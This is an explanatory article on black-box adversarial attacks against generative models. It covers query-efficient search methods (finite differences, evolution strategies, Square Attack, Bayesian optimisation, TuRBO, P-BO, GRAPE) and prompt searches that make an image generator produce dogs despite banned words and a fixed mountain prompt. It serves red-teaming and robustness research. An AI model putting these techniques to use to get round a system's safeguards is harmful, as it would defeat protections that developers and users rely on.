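# Black-Box Attacks on Generative Models with Few Queries, and Whether Such Tools Help Defence More Than Misuse

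## What is a black-box attack on a generative model?

A generative model turns an instruction, usually typed text called a prompt, into new text, images or other media. In a black-box attack, someone who can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see how the model works internally, searches for inputs that make it produce something its user or developer did not intend. The results range from harmless to dangerous. In a harmless example from *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "a picture of a mountain" and got pictures of mountains. When they put a few odd tokens (words or fragments of words) in front of the same phrase, the model consistently produced pictures of dogs, although the added text did not name a dog or any breed of dog. An optimisation program had found the added text by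 repeatedly testing prompts and measuring how dog-like the pictures were.

An adversarial input is one chosen to cause an unintended output. It is called an adversarial prompt when it is text for a generative model.

### How a prompt becomes an output

Text generators read and write tokens from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). At each step, the model computes a probability for every token. The program running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Even if the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, the chance of drawing the most likely token at seven steps in a row is only about 1 in 270, so the same prompt rarely gives the same long answer twice.

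A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. Near zero, it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set temperature to 1 by default for programmers. Several leading models now reject any other value, Aboulalaâ notes, so an outsider often cannot turn the randomness off.

Image generators add a stage in which a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and a text encoder turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a red cube", which one tokenizer splits into "a", "red", "cu" and "be". The same paper estimates that a widely used tokenizer breaks up about 32% of the words in a standard set of image captions. The image model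 starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the embeddings to steer every step, so the same prompt with new noise gives a new picture. Gibberish also gets split into tokens and turned into embeddings, so it can steer the picture whether or not a person can read it.

### What the attacker can see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. With the weights, the attacker can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to move the output in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's insides and uses the same interface as any other user. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as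 the model's design but not its weights.

A query is one input sent to the target model. Without gradients, queries are the attacker's only source of information, and the difficulty of an attack depends heavily on how much each one reveals. The clearest measurement of this comes from image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked the same classifier under three levels of feedback. Each time, they tried to make it assign a slightly altered photograph to a randomly chosen category.

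| What the attacker sees after each query | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all categories | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top category and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top category only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the last row, the attacker gets little more than a yes or no. Ilyas and colleagues repeatedly added random noise to the image, measured how robust the target category was to the noise, and used this as a substitute for the missing probability. Each measurement requires a batch of queries.

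A closed image generator reveals no probabilities, but it returns the whole picture, which the attacker can run through any scoring software. The feedback is then as fine-grained as the attacker's own score. Maus and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no score may be too sparse a signal for their method, because every failure gets the same score, however close it came to succeeding.

### The problem in symbols

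Maus and colleagues define the attacker's task as a minimisation. In slightly simpler notation, it is

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p \in A}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(R)\right], \qquad R \text{ drawn from } M_p$$

Here $p$ is a prompt, $A$ is the set of prompts the attacker may use, and $p^{*}$ is the best prompt in that set. $M_p$ is the model's probability distribution over responses to $p$, and $R$ is one response drawn from it. The loss $\ell(R)$ is a number that is low when $R$ is what the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, here the average loss over the responses the model might give, and "arg min" means the prompt with the lowest average loss. A search's objective is the quantity it is meant to lower or, in other set-ups, raise.

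Nobody can compute the true average from outside, so the attacker samples $n$ responses, $R_1$ to $R_n$, and uses

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(R_i)$$

in its place. For the dogs, the loss is $-\log g(R)_{\text{dog}}$, where $g$ is an ordinary image classifier and $g(R)_{\text{dog}}$ is the probability it gives to "dog". A picture that the classifier rates 90% likely to be a dog has a loss of about 0.1, and one that it rates at 1% has a loss of about 4.6. Maus and colleagues generated five pictures for each prompt and averaged.

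Trying every prompt is infeasible because filling four positions from the model's roughly 50,000 tokens gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

### How generators differ from classifiers as targets

Attacks of this kind are older than generative models. NIST traces the earliest known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, showed that adversarial examples exist for the simple classifiers in spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently used gradients to find adversarial examples. For image classifiers, the changes to an image could be too small for a person to notice. Black-box versions followed. Attacks on generators came later, partly by accident. In 2022, Daras and Dimakis reported that gibberish words from generated images could serve as prompts, and that one such phrase produced images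 of birds.

To attack an image classifier, an attacker takes a clean picture and changes each pixel by at most a small amount, often 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attack succeeds if the classifier changes its answer. The limit ensures that the picture still shows the same thing, so the new answer must be wrong. An attacker writes a prompt for a language model from scratch, and there is no agreed way to define a small change to a string of words. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this makes attacks on language models harder to define and compare, and they point out that researchers have still not solved even the small-perturbation problem for images after a decade of work. They also report the contrary view that a text generator's task seems simpler, because it may only need to avoid certain outputs whatever the input, while a classifier has to be right about every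 input. They reply that the same forbidden content can appear in many forms, including as answers to a series of harmless-looking questions.

The next difficulty is that the model's outputs are random. Suppose a prompt yields a dog 30% of the time. In a batch of five pictures, dogs will be in the majority about one time in six. A search that tests thousands of prompts and keeps the best scores will pick up many of these lucky batches, so the winning prompt needs to be retested on fresh samples. The opposite error, where a few samples miss something the prompt can produce, matters more for safety. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests with no adversarial wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its single most predictable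 response. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%.

That last figure also depends on how answers are judged harmful. A classifier's mistake is plain from its label, but a paragraph or a picture needs a judge, and at this scale the judge is another model. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by that error alone have marked about 63% of the requests as producing a harmful answer, so some of the rise may be judge error. The best of the five models finished at 17.9%, which limits how often the judge can have erred on that model's answers. Rando and colleagues add that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, and that judges can themselves be attacked. The dog experiment has a milder form of this weakness, because the search rewards whatever the classifier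 labels a dog. A separate judge is now standard. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses one model to propose prompts for the target generators, which include commercial services, and another to assess the safety of the text and the image separately, for a fixed number of rounds.

Generators are also slower to query than classifiers, because an image generator has to run its whole noise-removal process for every sample. Maus and colleagues say that scoring one prompt on a large model can take several minutes, even with only five samples. Their own hardware must have been far quicker, since they report that a complete run took 30 to 60 minutes and every run tried at least 1,000 prompts. For tasks like the mountain one, they allowed up to 10,000 prompts, which at five images each means up to 50,000 images for a single target.

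### What the attacker may type

There is no clean input that the attack must stay close to, so the limits on the attacker have to be set another way. Maus and colleagues define three threat models, or descriptions of what the attacker can and cannot do, each stricter than the one before.

- **Any prompt.** The attacker may use any sequence of tokens up to the length limit.
- **Related words banned.** The attacker may not use tokens that would produce the target by themselves. For dogs, that rules out "puppy", "labrador" and dog emojis.
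- **Related words banned, with fixed text to override.** The attacker must also leave a given phrase, such as "a picture of a mountain", untouched and may only add tokens in front of it.

The first of these is barely an attack. Someone who wants a picture of a dog and may type anything can type "dog", so it mainly tests whether the search works at all. The ban removes that shortcut. To draw up the list, the researchers ran each of the 50,000 tokens through the generator alone and banned those for which the classifier's log probability for the target was above −3, or about 5%. The rule is based on a token's effect on its own, not its meaning, so some related words are still allowed. For example, one published prompt for the category "ballplayer" contains "players".

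The third threat model, used for the dogs on the mountain, is the most informative. The fixed phrase specifies what the picture should show, so a dog is clearly wrong, much as a changed label is for a classifier. The attack is also harder, since the added tokens have to override an explicit request for something else. DebugML, the site where the team explained the work for a wider audience, describes the restrictions as a way to limit how noticeable the change is. They are only loosely equivalent to the pixel limit, which keeps changes to 8 steps in 255, too small for a person to see. Anyone reading the prompt would notice the strange words at the front, though they would not guess that the words meant "dog" to the model.

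### Why the number of queries matters

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent, or in the public interest, to find its failures before others do. Hardening means changing a model, or the system around it, so that attacks succeed less often. Knowledge or tools are dual use when they serve both protective and harmful ends. A program that finds adversarial prompts is dual use because the red teamer and the attacker would run the same code.

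They would also face the same practical limits on queries. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge for black-box attacks on classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues cite slow responses, rate limits and price as obstacles on commercial services. One image-screening service in 2018 charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack in the top row of the table would cost less than $30, and the one in the bottom row about $6,500. A search's query budget is the maximum number of queries it may use, and its sample efficiency is how good a result it reaches for a given number of queries.

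A more efficient search lets an attacker target models that were previously too slow or too expensive to attack. An attacker may also need only one success, and can sometimes search on a different model from the target. In an example from DebugML, a prompt found on Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, also made the closed model DALL-E 2 produce aeroplanes instead of an ocean.

Testers have a larger job than attackers, since they want to know how many failures there are, what kinds they are, and whether a repair has removed them. Answering each question uses part of their budget. Cost already affects which models they study. Maus and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments on open models because systematic tests of DALL-E 2 or ChatGPT might have been prohibitively expensive.

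## How can an optimiser search when it sees only outputs?

An optimiser is a program that searches for the input that scores best on an objective. In a black-box attack, it has only a list of the inputs it has tried and their scores. The simplest methods use each score to choose one step and then discard it. Bayesian optimisation keeps every score and fits a statistical model to the whole list. Maus and colleagues tried one method of each kind on prompts.

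Both kinds usually work on inputs made of numbers that can change by small amounts. A picture is already a list of numbers. For prompts, Maus and colleagues search over embeddings and turn each candidate back into ordinary tokens before querying the model, as the next section explains. With four tokens and 768 numbers per token, the search has 3,072 dimensions. The budget was 5,000 prompts in all but the hardest of their tasks, and some methods can't search that many dimensions within that budget.

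### Estimating slopes

The early black-box methods come from work on image classifiers. The gradient that a white-box attacker computes is a list of slopes, one per dimension: how fast the loss rises or falls as each number in the input changes. A black-box attacker can estimate the same slopes by trial. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this by raising one number in the image slightly, lowering it by the same amount and comparing the two losses:

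$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $x$ is the image and $h$ is the size of the nudge, which was 0.0001 in ZOO. The symbol $e_i$ means that only the $i$-th number in $x$ changes. This estimate is a central difference, the most common kind of finite difference.

Each slope takes two queries, so a full gradient in $p$ dimensions takes $2p$. That is 536,406 queries for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, and 6,144 for the prompt search, which has 3,072 dimensions. A budget of 5,000 queries would run out before the prompt search took its first step.

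ZOO gets round this by never computing the full gradient. It picks one number at random, estimates its slope with two queries and moves that number downhill:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\,\hat g_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice Chen and colleagues updated 128 numbers at a time and used Adam, a refinement of this rule that adjusts each step in the light of earlier slopes. For large images they first searched for a coarse pattern of changes, 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and enlarged it to fit. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues put the cost of targeted attacks that estimate slopes one pixel at a time at the order of millions of queries.

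Central differences also work poorly on generators because their outputs vary randomly. If the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, a central difference with $h = 0.0001$ has a random error of about 700, which would hide any real slope. Such a small change to an embedding would also usually leave the prompt unchanged, in which case the two scores would differ only by chance.

Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies, which change all the numbers at once, in random directions:

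$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x+\sigma u_i) - f(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets how far to move. The method tries each direction forwards and backwards, weights it by the difference in loss, and averages. It then takes a step:

$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(x - \eta\,\text{sign}(\hat g)\right)$$

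The sign function keeps only the direction in which each number should change, and "clip" brings the image back within the permitted range of changes.

The attacker can now choose how many queries to use for each estimate. With 25 random directions, an estimate takes 50 queries, so a budget of 5,000 allows 100 steps. The estimates are crude because, in 3,072 dimensions, 25 random directions capture on average less than 1% of the squared length of the true gradient. The steps still tend to go downhill, and many rough steps use queries more efficiently than a few exact ones. Ilyas and colleagues report needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods such as ZOO. Their targeted attacks still took a median of 11,550 queries, more than twice the budget for a prompt.

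### Random search

An attacker can also do without slopes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search, a technique that dates from 1963. Each step makes a random change $\delta$ and keeps it only if the loss falls:

$$x \leftarrow \begin{cases} x + \delta & \text{if } f(x+\delta) < f(x) \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Square Attack first covers the image with faint vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each step then uses one query to test a change $\delta$ that recolours a randomly placed square, shifting its pixels by the maximum permitted amount. The squares start at about 5% of the image and shrink on a fixed schedule.

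Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs with a limit of 10,000 queries each. On the classifier ResNet-50, every attack succeeded, after 73 queries on average. On Inception v3, the classifier that Ilyas and colleagues had attacked, the average was 197 queries and 0.3% of the attacks failed. On a third classifier, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half the photographs. Comparing these figures with Ilyas and colleagues' 11,550 queries is not fair, because their attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, while Andriushchenko and colleagues counted any wrong answer as success.

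Much of the efficiency comes from knowing what kind of model the target is. Scattering the same number of changed pixels and recolouring each one independently, instead of changing them in squares, raised the average number of queries on ResNet-50 from 73 to 401. Squares work well because these classifiers process images through convolutional filters, small square windows that slide across the picture. This advantage does not carry over to prompts, because an embedding has no neighbouring pixels. Maus and colleagues' version for prompts changes a random tenth of the embedding's numbers at each step.

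Random search can help defenders detect gradient masking, in which a defence makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the underlying errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to resist one type of small change, and attacked it with another type. A white-box attack that followed the gradients, with 100 fresh starts, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. A tester who relied on gradients would have thought the model much more robust than it was.

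### Modelling the objective

Random search keeps only the best input so far. A failed query also carries information, since inputs close to it will probably fail too. Bayesian optimisation uses that information by fitting a surrogate, which is a cheap statistical model of the objective, to all the past queries. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, set out the procedure for attacks on image classifiers:

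1. Query a few random inputs. They used five.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the scores so far.
3. Use an acquisition function, a rule that rates how useful each possible query would be, to choose the next input.
4. Query the target with that input, add the score to the list and go back to step 2, until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Steps 2 and 3 run on the attacker's own computer and use no queries. They take time, so the method makes most sense when each query is slow or expensive.

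The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For any untried input $x$ it gives a normal distribution, with a mean (the predicted score) and a variance (the uncertainty). Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, write them as

$$\mu_D(x) = \mu(x) + k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\left(y - \mu(X)\right)$$

$$\sigma^2_D(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

Here $X$ is the list of past inputs, $y$ their scores and $\mu$ the guess before any queries, often zero. The kernel $k$ measures how closely the scores of two inputs should agree. $K$ holds the kernel values for every pair of past inputs, plus an allowance for noise. The mean starts from the initial guess and moves towards the scores of similar inputs. The variance shrinks from its full value near past queries, and it depends on where those queries were but not on their scores.

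Suppose an optimiser starts with a guess of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input, and its only query so far returned 0.8 with no noise. For an input whose correlation with the queried one is 0.9, the predicted score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, a standard deviation of 0.44. For an input with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is 0.08 and the standard deviation is still 0.99, so the query gives almost no information about that input.

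Shukla and colleagues take the correlation from a Matérn kernel, as do the later papers discussed here:

$$\left(1 + \sqrt5\,r + \tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r}, \qquad r^2 = \sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}$$

The quantity $r$ is the distance between two inputs after dividing each dimension by its length scale $\ell_i$. A long length scale means that the objective changes slowly in that dimension. The optimiser estimates the length scales from the data during the search. The objective's values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.52 when $r = 1$ and 0.03 when $r = 3$.

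The noise allowance treats each score as partly luck, so one high score among mediocre neighbours does not raise the prediction all the way to that score. With generators, this gives some protection against the lucky batches of images described earlier. The surrogate here learns from a single number per query. A later section covers surrogates that learn from the whole output.

### Choosing the next query

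An optimiser that always queried the input with the highest predicted score would keep returning to places it already knew. If it always queried the most uncertain input, it would wander. Acquisition functions balance the two. The best-known one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new score would beat the best so far, $f^*$, counting any failure to beat it as zero. For an objective that the search is trying to raise, it is

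$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(f(x) - f^*, 0)\right] = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the surrogate's mean and standard deviation at $x$, $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $z$.

Say the objective is the average probability of "dog", and the best prompt so far scores 0.6. The surrogate offers two candidates:

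| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 0.6 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.040 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 37% | 0.076 |

For A, $z$ is 0 and the formula gives 0.1 × 0.399 = 0.040. For B, $z$ is −1/3 and the formula gives −0.1 × 0.369 + 0.3 × 0.377 = 0.076. The optimiser therefore queries B. B has a lower mean and is less likely to beat 0.6, but if it does, the margin is about 0.21 on average, compared with 0.08 for A.

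Thompson sampling reaches a similar balance through random sampling. The optimiser draws one function at random from all those that fit the data, favouring those the surrogate considers more plausible, and queries the input where that function is best. If the uncertainties about A and B were independent, this would choose B about 38% of the time. The method is convenient when the attacker can send several queries at once, because ten draws give ten queries, usually different ones, with no change to the procedure.

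### Why many dimensions cause trouble

Shukla and colleagues describe Bayesian optimisation as suited to problems with few dimensions where each query uses a lot of resources. An early attack using this method, on a spam filter, searched a space of 57 dimensions.

Part of the difficulty is that, for a fixed difference per dimension, the kernel gives two inputs' scores a lower correlation as the number of dimensions grows. If two inputs differ by a tenth of a length scale in every dimension, then in 4 dimensions they are 0.2 length scales apart and their scores have a correlation of 0.97. In 3,072 dimensions, they are 5.5 length scales apart and the correlation is 0.0003. Unless the length scales are much longer, each query gives the surrogate information only about a tiny neighbourhood.

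*Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) traces the failure to two causes. First, no realistic query budget can cover the space, so the surrogate stays highly uncertain almost everywhere and the acquisition function keeps sending queries to unexplored regions instead of improving on good inputs. Second, a standard Gaussian process assumes the same length scales throughout, but the objective may, for instance, be flat over most of the space and steep in a few spots.

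One remedy is to search fewer dimensions. Shukla and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to find a coarse pattern of at most 18 by 18 pixels in three colour channels, or 972 numbers, and enlarged it to cover the photograph. In one example, a classifier that had recognised a white wolf labelled the altered picture a shower curtain. They report using up to 80% fewer queries than the best earlier attacks when the query budget was small. But Andriushchenko and colleagues later found that Square Attack succeeded more often than this method over the first 200 queries, where Bayesian optimisation should be strongest.

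A later paper, *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024), allowed 1,000 queries per photograph. A newer version of Bayesian optimisation fooled the classifier Inception v3 on 89.2% of the photographs, compared with 76.8% for Square Attack. On another classifier, MobileNet-v2, both methods reached 97.8%, but Square Attack needed fewer queries, averaging 95 against 133. Modelling the objective therefore does not always give an advantage over Square Attack on images. Square Attack's squares and stripes do not help with prompts, however.

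### Trust regions

Eriksson and colleagues proposed TuRBO (trust region Bayesian optimisation). It fits a Gaussian process inside a box around the best input so far, and the acquisition function chooses the next query only from within that box. The Gaussian process therefore only has to be accurate in one small region. If scores are noisy, TuRBO centres the box on the input with the best predicted score, which may not be the input with the best observed score.

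Simple rules set the size of the box. In Eriksson and colleagues' settings, each side starts at 0.8 of the full range of its dimension. A batch of queries succeeds if at least one of them beats the best score so far, and otherwise fails.

- **Doubling.** After three successes in a row, the sides double, up to a maximum of 1.6.
- **Halving.** After $\lceil d/q \rceil$ failures in a row, the sides halve. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $q$ is the number of queries in a batch, and the brackets mean rounding up.
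- **Restarting.** When the sides fall below 1/128 of the range, TuRBO discards the box and its surrogate and starts again elsewhere with a new box of the original size. From the starting size, this takes seven halvings.

The sides are longer in dimensions where the surrogate has a long length scale, and the volume stays the same.

A box with a side of 0.8 restricts the search in 3,072 dimensions because it fills only about 10⁻²⁹⁸ of the space. TuRBO picks each query by Thompson sampling from up to 5,000 candidates. In a large problem, each candidate differs from the centre of the box in only about 20 dimensions, which limits the search further.

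The halving rule does not transfer directly to prompts. With 3,072 dimensions, the formula allows at least 3,072 failed queries before the first halving, whatever the batch size. Maus and colleagues end a run after 1,000 prompts in a row without progress, or 3,000 in the hardest task. Their box would never have shrunk under the original formula, so a prompt search on that budget needs to halve the box after fewer failures.

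To test whether local surrogates predict better, Eriksson and colleagues used a robot-control problem with 14 dimensions. They fitted one Gaussian process to 4,000 points from 20 small regions, and a separate one to the 200 points in each region. The local models predicted better in all 50 trials, despite having a twentieth of the data. In the search itself, TuRBO reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 evaluations, while the reported median for an earlier large-scale Bayesian method was 8.3 after 30,000. On an artificial test function with 200 dimensions, TuRBO found the best solutions, while methods with a single global model made little progress. That was the largest problem in the paper, and the prompt search has 15 times as many dimensions.

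TuRBO gives up information to keep its search focused. A restart discards a surrogate that may have taken thousands of queries to build. TuRBO can also run several boxes at once and use Thompson sampling to choose which one gets the next query, but each box has its own surrogate, which uses no data from the others. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) describes this lack of consistency between local models as an unsolved problem.

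Since then, the case against searching the whole space at once has weakened. Suwandi and Yin report that standard Bayesian optimisation has proved surprisingly competitive on some problems with many dimensions when researchers choose the kernel and its settings well. One successful change, by Hvarfner and colleagues in 2024, gives the surrogate a prior that favours longer length scales when there are more dimensions. In the example above, making every length scale about 28 times longer would restore the correlation in 3,072 dimensions to 0.97. With poor starting values, the fitting procedure may stall before it finds such length scales. The improvement depends on the problem, and in Suwandi and Yin's tests of attacks, TuRBO still needed fewer queries.

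### Starting from a substitute model

An attacker often has another model at hand that does the same job as the target. Queries to that model are free, and its weights are available. Older attacks used it to produce adversarial inputs directly, in the hope that they would also work on the target, or borrowed its gradients to guide a search. Cheng and colleagues use it to give the surrogate a better starting guess. Their method, P-BO (prior-guided Bayesian optimisation), replaces the usual initial guess of zero with the loss of the substitute model, $f'$:

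$$\mu_D(x) = \lambda f'(x) + k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\left(y - \lambda f'(X)\right)$$

The Gaussian process now only has to learn the difference between the two models. If they behave alike, the difference is small and a few queries are enough. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much P-BO relies on the substitute, and P-BO re-estimates it after every query as the value that best fits the scores so far. P-BO's acquisition function is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and it queries the input with the highest total.

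On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, P-BO fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on every image after 15 queries on average, compared with 83 for Bayesian optimisation without a substitute. The median was 11 queries, and every run begins with ten random ones, so at least half the attacks succeeded by the first query chosen using the surrogate. Most of this speed came from the substitute, which had in effect already solved the problem.

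A substitute that resembles the target too little can be worse than none. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the search can fall short of the best possible result, and this bound grows with the difference between the two loss functions. The substitute did make the search worse on ImageNet, a harder set of larger photographs. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, P-BO fooled Inception v3 on 60.8% of the images, compared with 89.2% for plain Bayesian optimisation. With an adjustable $\lambda$, it reached 91.4%, and the average number of queries fell from 169 to 115. After a few queries, $\lambda$ had settled near 0.4 on ImageNet and near 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

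P-BO also worked on models that generate text. Cheng and colleagues slightly changed photographs so that a model's caption would leave out the main object. Against the captioning model InstructBLIP, with a similar open model as the substitute, P-BO succeeded on 95.8% of 120 photographs after an average of 13 queries. Plain Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 68.3% after an average of 96. The search changed only the photograph's pixels, not the written prompt, so it didn't have to turn numbers back into words.

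### Preferring steep directions

The most recent of these methods, GRAPE (Suwandi and Yin, August 2026), returns to following slopes. Although no query returns a slope, a Gaussian process that predicts the objective everywhere also predicts its slope in every direction, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. An earlier method, MPD, used these predictions to choose the direction most likely to lead downhill.

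Suwandi and Yin point out that the most likely descent may be a very shallow one. Suppose the surrogate predicts a slope of −2 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and a slope of −0.2 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both predictions are two standard deviations below zero, so both directions have a 97.7% chance of going down, and MPD rates them equally. GRAPE ranks directions by the expected decrease given that the direction does go down:

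$$\mathbb{E}[-s \mid s < 0] = \sigma\left[\frac{\phi(\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)} - \gamma\right], \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $s$ is the slope, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its predicted mean and standard deviation. The score is about 2.05 for the steep direction and 0.21 for the shallow one.

This score ignores the probability that a direction leads downhill. A direction with a predicted slope of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 would score 2.39 and beat both others, though it leads uphill half the time. Multiplying the score by the probability of descent, as expected improvement does, would put the steep direction ahead, with 2.01 against 1.20 for the zero-slope direction. Suwandi and Yin regard the preference for uncertain directions as useful exploration, but they accept that a high score may reflect only the surrogate's uncertainty. GRAPE therefore makes five queries near the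 current input before it moves, chosen to reduce uncertainty about the slopes as much as possible. It then takes up to 30 steps, updating the surrogate after each one, and repeats the cycle.

Suwandi and Yin tested GRAPE against eight other methods on attacks where any wrong answer counted as success. The targets were two small image classifiers, one for the handwritten digits of MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, so the tests did not cover generative models. The table gives the average number of queries per attack for GRAPE and five of the other methods.

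| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 1,971 | 3,222 |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 1,589 | 2,563 |
| The same, with rescaled length scales | 1,381 | 2,114 |
| TuRBO | 1,143 | 1,239 |
| NeST-BO, which also models curvature | 719 | 1,123 |
| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |

The reported speed-up averages 5.4 times across all eight competing methods, including random queries. Against the closest of these, NeST-BO, it was 3.3 times on both sets of images.

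The new ranking seems to matter more than the extra queries. On MNIST, MPD needed 827 queries, and adding the uncertainty-reducing queries lowered that only to 741. GRAPE's ranking with randomly chosen exploratory queries needed 371. Some of the gain may come from step size, though, because GRAPE's steps were ten times as long as those of standard MPD, relative to the size of the search region.

The rivals also look slow beside earlier results. On CIFAR-10, standard Bayesian optimisation took 2,563 queries in this comparison, but Cheng and colleagues' version took 83 on average, with a success rate of 99.6% and a nominally tighter limit on the changes to each pixel. The two studies used different classifiers and counted failed attacks differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 30-fold gap. GRAPE itself took 341 queries, which is also more than 83. The comparison left out Square Attack,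 natural evolution strategies and P-BO, so the 5.4 figure describes GRAPE's lead only over these rivals as Suwandi and Yin ran them.

GRAPE's one result on prompts comes from a task that was not an attack. The aim was to search a fixed list of 5,014 prompts, already scored by other researchers, for the instruction that made a language model most accurate at mathematics. GRAPE came closer to the best score on the list than any rival method. When it proposed a point between prompts, the program moved to the nearest prompt on the list. Suwandi and Yin say this may limit the progress of each step.

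## How are prompts optimised, and what did the first experiments find?

GRAPE could move to the nearest prompt on a short list. Four-token prompts are far too numerous to list, but a search can still move to the nearest token in each position separately. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) call this token space projection in *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models*, an alternative title for the paper that the dogs-on-the-mountain example comes from. They presented the work at a 2023 workshop on adversarial machine learning, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they attacked.

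### From embeddings to words

Most of the 3,072-number lists that the search can propose correspond to no text at all, so every candidate goes through a conversion before it reaches the model:

1. The optimiser, either TuRBO or a version of Square Attack, proposes four embeddings.
2. A program replaces each one with the allowed token whose embedding is closest.
3. The program sends the resulting text to the target model, in front of the fixed phrase if there is one, and collects five outputs.
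4. Scoring software computes the loss for each output, and the optimiser receives the average.
5. The optimiser uses that score to propose the next four embeddings.

"Closest" means the smallest straight-line distance. A proposed embedding $e$ becomes the token

$$\text{proj}(e) = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{allow}}}{\arg\min}\ \lVert v_t - e \rVert_2$$

where $v_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $\mathcal{T}_{\text{allow}}$ is the set of allowed tokens. To ban a word, the researchers leave it out of this set, and any embedding near it then turns into the closest permitted token. The target model only ever receives text, so the attack remains black-box. The embeddings can come from a public model, because the search uses them only to decide which tokens are neighbours.

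Projection makes the objective flat in places. If each embedding were a single number and three tokens sat at 0, 1 and 4, every value between 0.5 and 2.5 would become the middle token. Moving within that range would change nothing, but a small step from 2.4 to 2.6 would change the word and perhaps the whole picture. *Dealing with Categorical and Integer-valued Variables in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) points out that a standard Gaussian process cannot model regions where the objective is constant. It proposes rounding inside the kernel too, so that the surrogate is constant in the same regions.

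*Bayesian Optimization over Discrete and Mixed Spaces via Probabilistic Reparameterization* (Daulton, Balandat and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse possible outcome, in which the optimiser keeps proposing a point that looks promising but rounds to something it has already tested. With prompts, a repeat query still has some use, because it draws five new images and makes the average more reliable. Daulton and colleagues avoid the problem by searching over the probability of choosing each option. For a four-token prompt, that would take a probability for every token in every position, or about 198,000 numbers. Maus and colleagues' method includes neither correction.

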